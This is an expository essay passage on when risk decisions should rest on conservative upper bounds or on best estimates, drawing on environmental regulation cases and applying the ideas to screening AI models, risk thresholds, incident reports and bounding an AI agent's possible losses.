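The trend reverses once an injury crash counts as more than 17 damage-only crashes. Crash data cannot determine the right weight, because it depends on how much worse people consider an injury to be than damage alone. The MIT tracker's ratings cannot be used as weights either. If damage were rated 1 and an injury 3, one injury crash would count the same as three damage-only crashes, which nobody intended the ratings to mean.

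Weighting also makes the rate less stable. If a death counted as 1,000 damage-only crashes, one fatal crash would raise the first year's figure in the middle row from 14.5 to about 24.5. Analysts can avoid mistaking one crash for a trend by publishing separate rates for damage, injuries and deaths next to the weighted figure.

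## When should a decision rest on a bound, and when on a best estimate?

Choosing between a bound and a best estimate requires a judgement about how much worse it is to underestimate a harm than to overestimate it, much as weighting an injury requires a judgement about how badly people want to avoid one.

Suppose an engineer must choose a dose to design a shield for. Every millisievert by which the real dose exceeds that figure costs *u* in harm to workers, and every millisievert by which it falls short costs *o* in wasted shielding. Let *F* be the chance that the real dose is below the figure. Raising the figure by a small unit

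- saves *u* per unit if the real dose is higher, which has a chance of 1 − *F*
- wastes *o* per unit if the real dose is lower, which has a chance of *F*.

The engineer should keep raising the figure as long as *u* × (1 − *F*) is greater than *o* × *F*. The two are equal when *F* = *u*/(*u* + *o*), so the estimate with the lowest expected cost is the *u*/(*u* + *o*) quantile (a percentile written as a fraction). Economists use the same rule to calculate how many newspapers a seller should order.

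An engineer who uses the 95th percentile therefore acts as if underestimating were 19 times as costly as overestimating, because 19/(19 + 1) is 0.95. Finkel made this point about cancer risks in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). The table applies the rule to the worker's dose from the first section, which had a median of 15 mSv and a 95th percentile of 60 mSv.

| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating | Best percentile | Dose to design for |
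|---|---|---|
| The same | 50th | 15 mSv |
| 3 times | 75th | 26 mSv |
| 9 times | 90th | 44 mSv |
| 19 times | 95th | 60 mSv |
| 99 times | 99th | 107 mSv |

Central estimates also involve value judgements. As Finkel explains, an analyst who reports the median treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, and one who reports the mode tries to avoid being wrong at all, regardless of the size or direction of the error. The mean suits decisions that depend on total harm. A company deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price should compare the price with the average harm the safeguard would prevent, which neither the median nor the 95th percentile gives.

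### A single limit

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting. Suppose that failing to protect against a dose above the limit is 19 times as bad as protecting against a dose below it. Protection is then worthwhile whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is more than 5%, or equivalently, whenever the 95th percentile is above the limit. The worker has a 37% chance of receiving more than 20 mSv, so protection is worthwhile if failing to protect when it is needed is more than about 1.7 times as bad as protecting when it is not.

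A bound works well here because the engineer needs to know only whether the bound is above or below the limit. If it is below, a more accurate figure would not change the decision. However, the calculation treats all missed dangers as equally bad, no matter how far above the limit they are, so if the harm keeps growing with the dose, the engineer should use the mean harm instead.

### Several risks

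A bound can mislead people who have to choose between risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, imagine two substances, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous as B. Analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, so B appears 2.5 times as dangerous as A. A regulator who banned B might push people towards A and increase the harm.

Estimates can differ in how conservative they are even when analysts follow the same rule for every substance. In Finkel's example, analysts assume that someone lives at the edge of each hazardous waste site. That is nearly correct if a house stands there and very pessimistic if the nearest one is hundreds of yards away. One estimate might have a 1 in 10 chance of being too low and another a 1 in 1,000 chance, but a reader would see only the estimates, not those chances.

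Nichols and Zeckhauser give a second example in which the bound itself is accurate. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. B has the higher upper bound, but its mean risk is 1 in 20,000, so someone who chose A for its lower upper bound would double their chance of cancer.

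Best estimates make rankings of risks fairer, but the rankings are still uncertain. Suppose two independent risks are lognormal, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median, and one median is twice the other. The risk with the lower median still has a 36% chance of being the larger one. Finkel therefore recommends estimating the ratio of two risks along with its uncertainty. In this example the best estimate of the ratio is 2, but the 90% range runs from about 1/13 to 52, so a small difference in cost could reasonably decide which risk to tackle first.

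### The dispute over environmental regulation

Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote in 1986 that US regulators estimated cancer risks much more cautiously than other risks. When the Environmental Protection Agency decided in 1985 to cut the lead in petrol, critics objected that the new petrol would probably contain more benzene, which causes cancer. The Agency estimated the risk from benzene by extrapolating from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million to outdoor air with several parts per billion. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had found at or near current exposures, and its estimate of deaths from heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59.

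Even so, the Agency estimated that benzene at petrol stations caused fewer than four cancers a year, while cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. The unequal caution in the two estimates didn't affect the decision because the gap between them was so large. If the figures had been closer, it might have led the Agency to leave lead in petrol.

Later evidence came from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) examined 141 sites and found that the Agency's conservative inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high as mean inputs did. Multiplying together three inputs, each set at three times its mean, would produce the same excess. With mean inputs, more than 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into a range where the Agency could choose whether to require one.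 Most of the other sites would still have required a clean-up.

Switching from conservative bounds to means would not have fixed all of Superfund's problems. In *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (1997), Viscusi and Hamilton complained that the EPA gave a risk to one person the same weight as a risk to a large population, and counted people who might someday live near a site as if they already did. A reply in *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that counting people would leave pollution in place unless its victims were "lucky enough to be many in number". These are disagreements about whom to protect, and changing the percentile cannot settle them. Some errors also understated the danger. *Superfund and real risks* (1994), by the same researchers, reported that some chemicals at the sites were far more dangerous than people generally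 appreciated.

### Finkel's reply

Finkel had already answered the earlier critics by arguing that many assessments were less conservative than they looked. Analysts considered it cautious to assume that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose, but for vinyl chloride, a line fitted to the high-dose results gave a potency nine times lower than one fitted to the low-dose results. Assessments also treated everyone as equally susceptible, although Finkel's preliminary work suggested that one person in 20 might be about 25 times as susceptible as the average. Pessimistic assumptions in one part of an assessment may therefore only compensate for what analysts left out of another.

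One check compared predictions from animal tests with human data for 23 substances. The two were similar on average, with large errors in both directions. This is good evidence that the predictions were not generally exaggerated for those substances. But Finkel expected critics to reply that the comparison left out every chemical that causes cancer in rodents and has no known effect in people, and those are the chemicals for which exaggeration is most likely.

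When data are scarce, an upper bound can be more stable than a best estimate. Two otherwise identical animal studies whose results differed by a single tumour gave best estimates that differed by a factor of 174, but upper bounds that differed by only 25%. A regulator who used the best estimate could reach opposite decisions depending on which laboratory had done the work. Using the upper bound would make the decisions more consistent, but both laboratories' bounds could still be far too high.

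According to Resources for the Future's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, new research had lowered the official risk estimate in every re-evaluation proposed up to then, generally by about a factor of ten. Finkel suspected that this partly reflected which studies industry chose to fund. He also questioned the new estimates. The Environmental Protection Agency had cut its estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 8.8, using a model with 46 biological inputs, each set at its best estimate. When two government scientists varied the inputs over plausible ranges, they found more than a 5% chance that the agency's estimate should have gone up.

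Finkel and his opponents also disagreed about what to do when two theories give different risk estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser would average the estimates, weighting each by its probability. If scientists give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the average is 1.9 in 100,000. Finkel objected that such an average may describe something that cannot exist, such as a chemical with half a safe threshold. The average is still the right figure for predicting the number of cancers across many such chemicals. But a regulator considering a single chemical needs to see both estimates and their probabilities, because the average hides the fact that research could show which theory is correct.

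### Reporting a range

The National Academies' *Standards for Risk Assessment* reviewed rules that the White House budget office proposed in 2006. The reviewers agreed that a single estimate can mislead and that agencies should present a range of plausible risks. They objected that the proposal did not define "plausible" clearly and used "central" and "expected" as if they meant the same thing. They also warned that a population-wide average would not protect children or people who are ill unless the agency calculated separate averages for those groups.

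The reviewers allowed an exception for NASA's limits on chemicals in spacecraft. Like the engineer with the shield, the engineers who design the air system want one number to aim for, and an accident would be devastating. NASA therefore publishes a single protective value and explains how it derived it.

### Does a bound mix facts with values?

Aven (2016), in *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments*, concludes that analysts should avoid conservatism altogether because it prevents meaningful comparisons between options. He recommends that they instead use their best judgement, test how sensitive the result is to their assumptions, and state how strong the knowledge behind the result is.

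A related objection is that conservatism mixes facts with value judgements. Many people dread cancer more than a car crash. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that a government might therefore give more weight to preventing a cancer death, but they think it should do so openly when it decides what to spend, rather than by exaggerating the chance of cancer. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) explains that cautious default values contain the judgements of analysts who do not make the final decision and don't always tell the decision-maker what they assumed.

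The best argument for a conservative default is that someone has to choose a number even when there is almost no evidence. A best judgement would then be a guess, which people who would benefit from a low figure could easily dispute. A default that a regulator has published in advance protects the public until better evidence arrives, and everyone can see in which direction it is biased. The Institute of Medicine accepts defaults if information is inadequate, or if a fuller analysis is unlikely to change the decision. Elliott (2019), in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, similarly argues that scientists should manage value-laden judgements rather than pretend they can avoid them.

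A cautious default works only if it protects against the more harmful error. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes the case for caution that the economist Talbot Page made in 1978. He wanted regulators to weigh the consequences and probability of wrongly calling something safe against those of wrongly calling it dangerous. For a food colouring, which people can easily do without, he thought "at least a reasonable doubt" about its safety was enough to treat it as hazardous. That would be a poor rule for a drug that keeps patients alive. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects more generally that a strong duty of precaution forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

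### Screening and comparing AI systems

A bound suits a developer who is screening a new model for dangerous abilities, because the decision is yes-or-no and one of the possible errors may be irreversible. Precautionary classification lets the developer act on a bound without calculating it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest an even earlier filter, the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can measure computing easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. A computing threshold can therefore identify models that deserve a closer look, but it can't show that the rest are safe.

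Best estimates are more useful for dividing a budget between, say, cybersecurity and biological safeguards. They are also easier to add across companies. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) points out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion concerns one company at a time. If ten companies each cause an expected $20 million of damage a year, the expected total is $200 million, whether or not their accidents are related. Adding the ten companies' 95th percentiles would usually give a figure well above the 95th percentile of their total damage.

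### What should a developer compare with a risk threshold?

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm, such as the chance that criminals use a model to cause a stated economic loss. The UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

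Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds could help to align companies' decisions with public concern and make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing its results. They worry mainly that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. Companies could also consult risk thresholds directly, as one consideration among several.

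A threshold is also incomplete unless it specifies which estimate a developer must compare with it. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The developer's median estimate is 1 in 100,000, and the uncertainty is lognormal with a 95th percentile 30 times the median.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Against a limit of 10 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes easily |
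| Mean | 8.5 in 100,000 | Just passes |
| 95th percentile | 30 in 100,000 | Fails |

If the estimate is sound, the mean is the right figure to use for a limit on the chance of catastrophe, for the same reason that chemical B was safer than chemical A. The developer should then act as if the chance were 8.5 in 100,000. But the mean depends heavily on the assumed tail, and the company that calculated it wants to release the model. A regulator could reasonably guard against both problems by requiring the 95th percentile instead. It should say publicly that this adds a margin for unreliable estimates, so that it can reduce the margin if the estimates improve.

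Caputo and colleagues would use numbers where possible, and suggest starting with cyberattacks because records and methods already exist for them. If the error bars are too wide, they would have developers define each tier by a scenario, with full harm in the highest tier and partial harm in lower ones. If that is also impossible, they would use capabilities instead.

### First and final incident reports

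Someone who receives the first report of an AI incident may have to decide within hours whether to switch the system off. Like the officials at Fukushima, that person needs an upper bound on the harm as well as the amount confirmed so far.

By the time the final report is written, the urgent decisions have been made. Analysts will use the report to compare incidents and follow trends, so it should give a best estimate of the harm done, with a range.

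### Delay, false alarms and irreversible harm

A test that uses an upper bound on hazard catches more dangerous models than one that uses a best estimate, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose a developer screens 100 models, two of which are dangerous. The upper bound flags both dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, while the best estimate flags one dangerous model and two harmless ones. If each false alarm delays a release at a cost of $10 million, the bound's 16 extra false alarms cost $160 million, so the bound is worth using only if missing a dangerous model would cost more than that.

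Companies may overstate what a precaution would cost them. According to a 1974 industry study, a limit on vinyl chloride in US workplaces would force makers of PVC plastic to raise prices by about 80% or shut down. By April 1975, after a court had upheld the rule, the main producers expected prices to rise by about 5%. Finkel uses this case to argue that cost estimates deserve the same suspicion as risk estimates.

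A developer can usually end a delay when better evidence arrives, but cannot recall an open-weight model after release. This is a good reason to treat underestimating a hazard as worse than overestimating it early on. *On the reliability of expert's assessments* (Brito, 2018) similarly advises operators of underwater robots to use pessimistic estimates of loss for early missions in extreme environments. The argument weakens as operators gain experience.

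Delay can also do permanent harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about withholding a good one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a model that helps doctors. Caputo and colleagues want developers to consider such benefits, but acknowledge that nobody can yet measure them well enough for a proper comparison.

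Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. If the loss grew with the square of the number killed, they note, preventing a million separate deaths would be worth no more than preventing one accident that killed 1,000. Their argument is convincing for the scattered cancers they had in mind, but less so for an AI disaster from which a society might never recover, because the loss would include everything that society could have done later. People who consider such a disaster especially bad should still follow their advice to assign it a greater loss and leave the estimate of its probability unchanged.

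### A procedure for screening and reporting

Suppose a company wants to know whether a single failure of its AI agent could cost customers more than $10 million. It could proceed as follows:

1. Calculate a simple bound. The agent has access to the records of 2,000 customers, and none of them could lose more than $20,000, so the bound is $40 million.
2. Stop if the bound is below the limit. Aven accepts that a pessimistic calculation that meets the limit is strong support for thinking the real risk does too. Here the bound is too high, so the company continues.
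3. Refine the input that matters most. Using the mean number of affected customers (20) would reduce the result to $400,000, while using the mean loss per customer ($3,000) would reduce it only to $6 million. The company therefore studies the agent's access first. It finds that one failure can reach at most 400 customers, which lowers the bound to $8 million.
4. Check for sudden jumps in consequence. The maximum loss of $20,000 assumes that the company can restore records from backups. If the agent could delete the backups as well, each customer might lose $200,000 and the bound would be $80 million.
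5. Report the bound and the best estimate together, with every deliberate pessimism or optimism.

The company should check for jumps even if the first bound is below the limit. The Safety Directors Forum gives the example of a radioactive liquid whose activity varies. At its highest activity, the liquid might heat itself, which would make new kinds of accident possible. Multiplying the dose from a cooler liquid by a safety factor would not reveal these accidents.

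If the number of customers and the loss per customer are independent, the mean loss from a failure is 20 × $3,000, or $60,000. The company would report that figure next to the bound of $8 million, with a record like this:

| Assumption | Direction | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| A failure affects every customer it can reach | Pessimistic | 20 times the mean number |
| Every customer loses the maximum | Pessimistic | Nearly 7 times the mean loss |
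| Backups survive | Optimistic | $80 million if they do not |
| Nobody widens the agent's access | Optimistic | $40 million if one failure can again reach all 2,000 customers |

British nuclear regulators ask for optimistic assumptions as well as pessimistic ones, and the company has to keep checking the optimistic rows. The Forum also recommends replacing vague caution with a measured margin where possible. If engineers later find that a failure could reach 600 customers, they can see that the bound has risen to $12 million. They would then have to restrict the agent's access or justify a lower maximum loss, rather than simply call the original estimate conservative.
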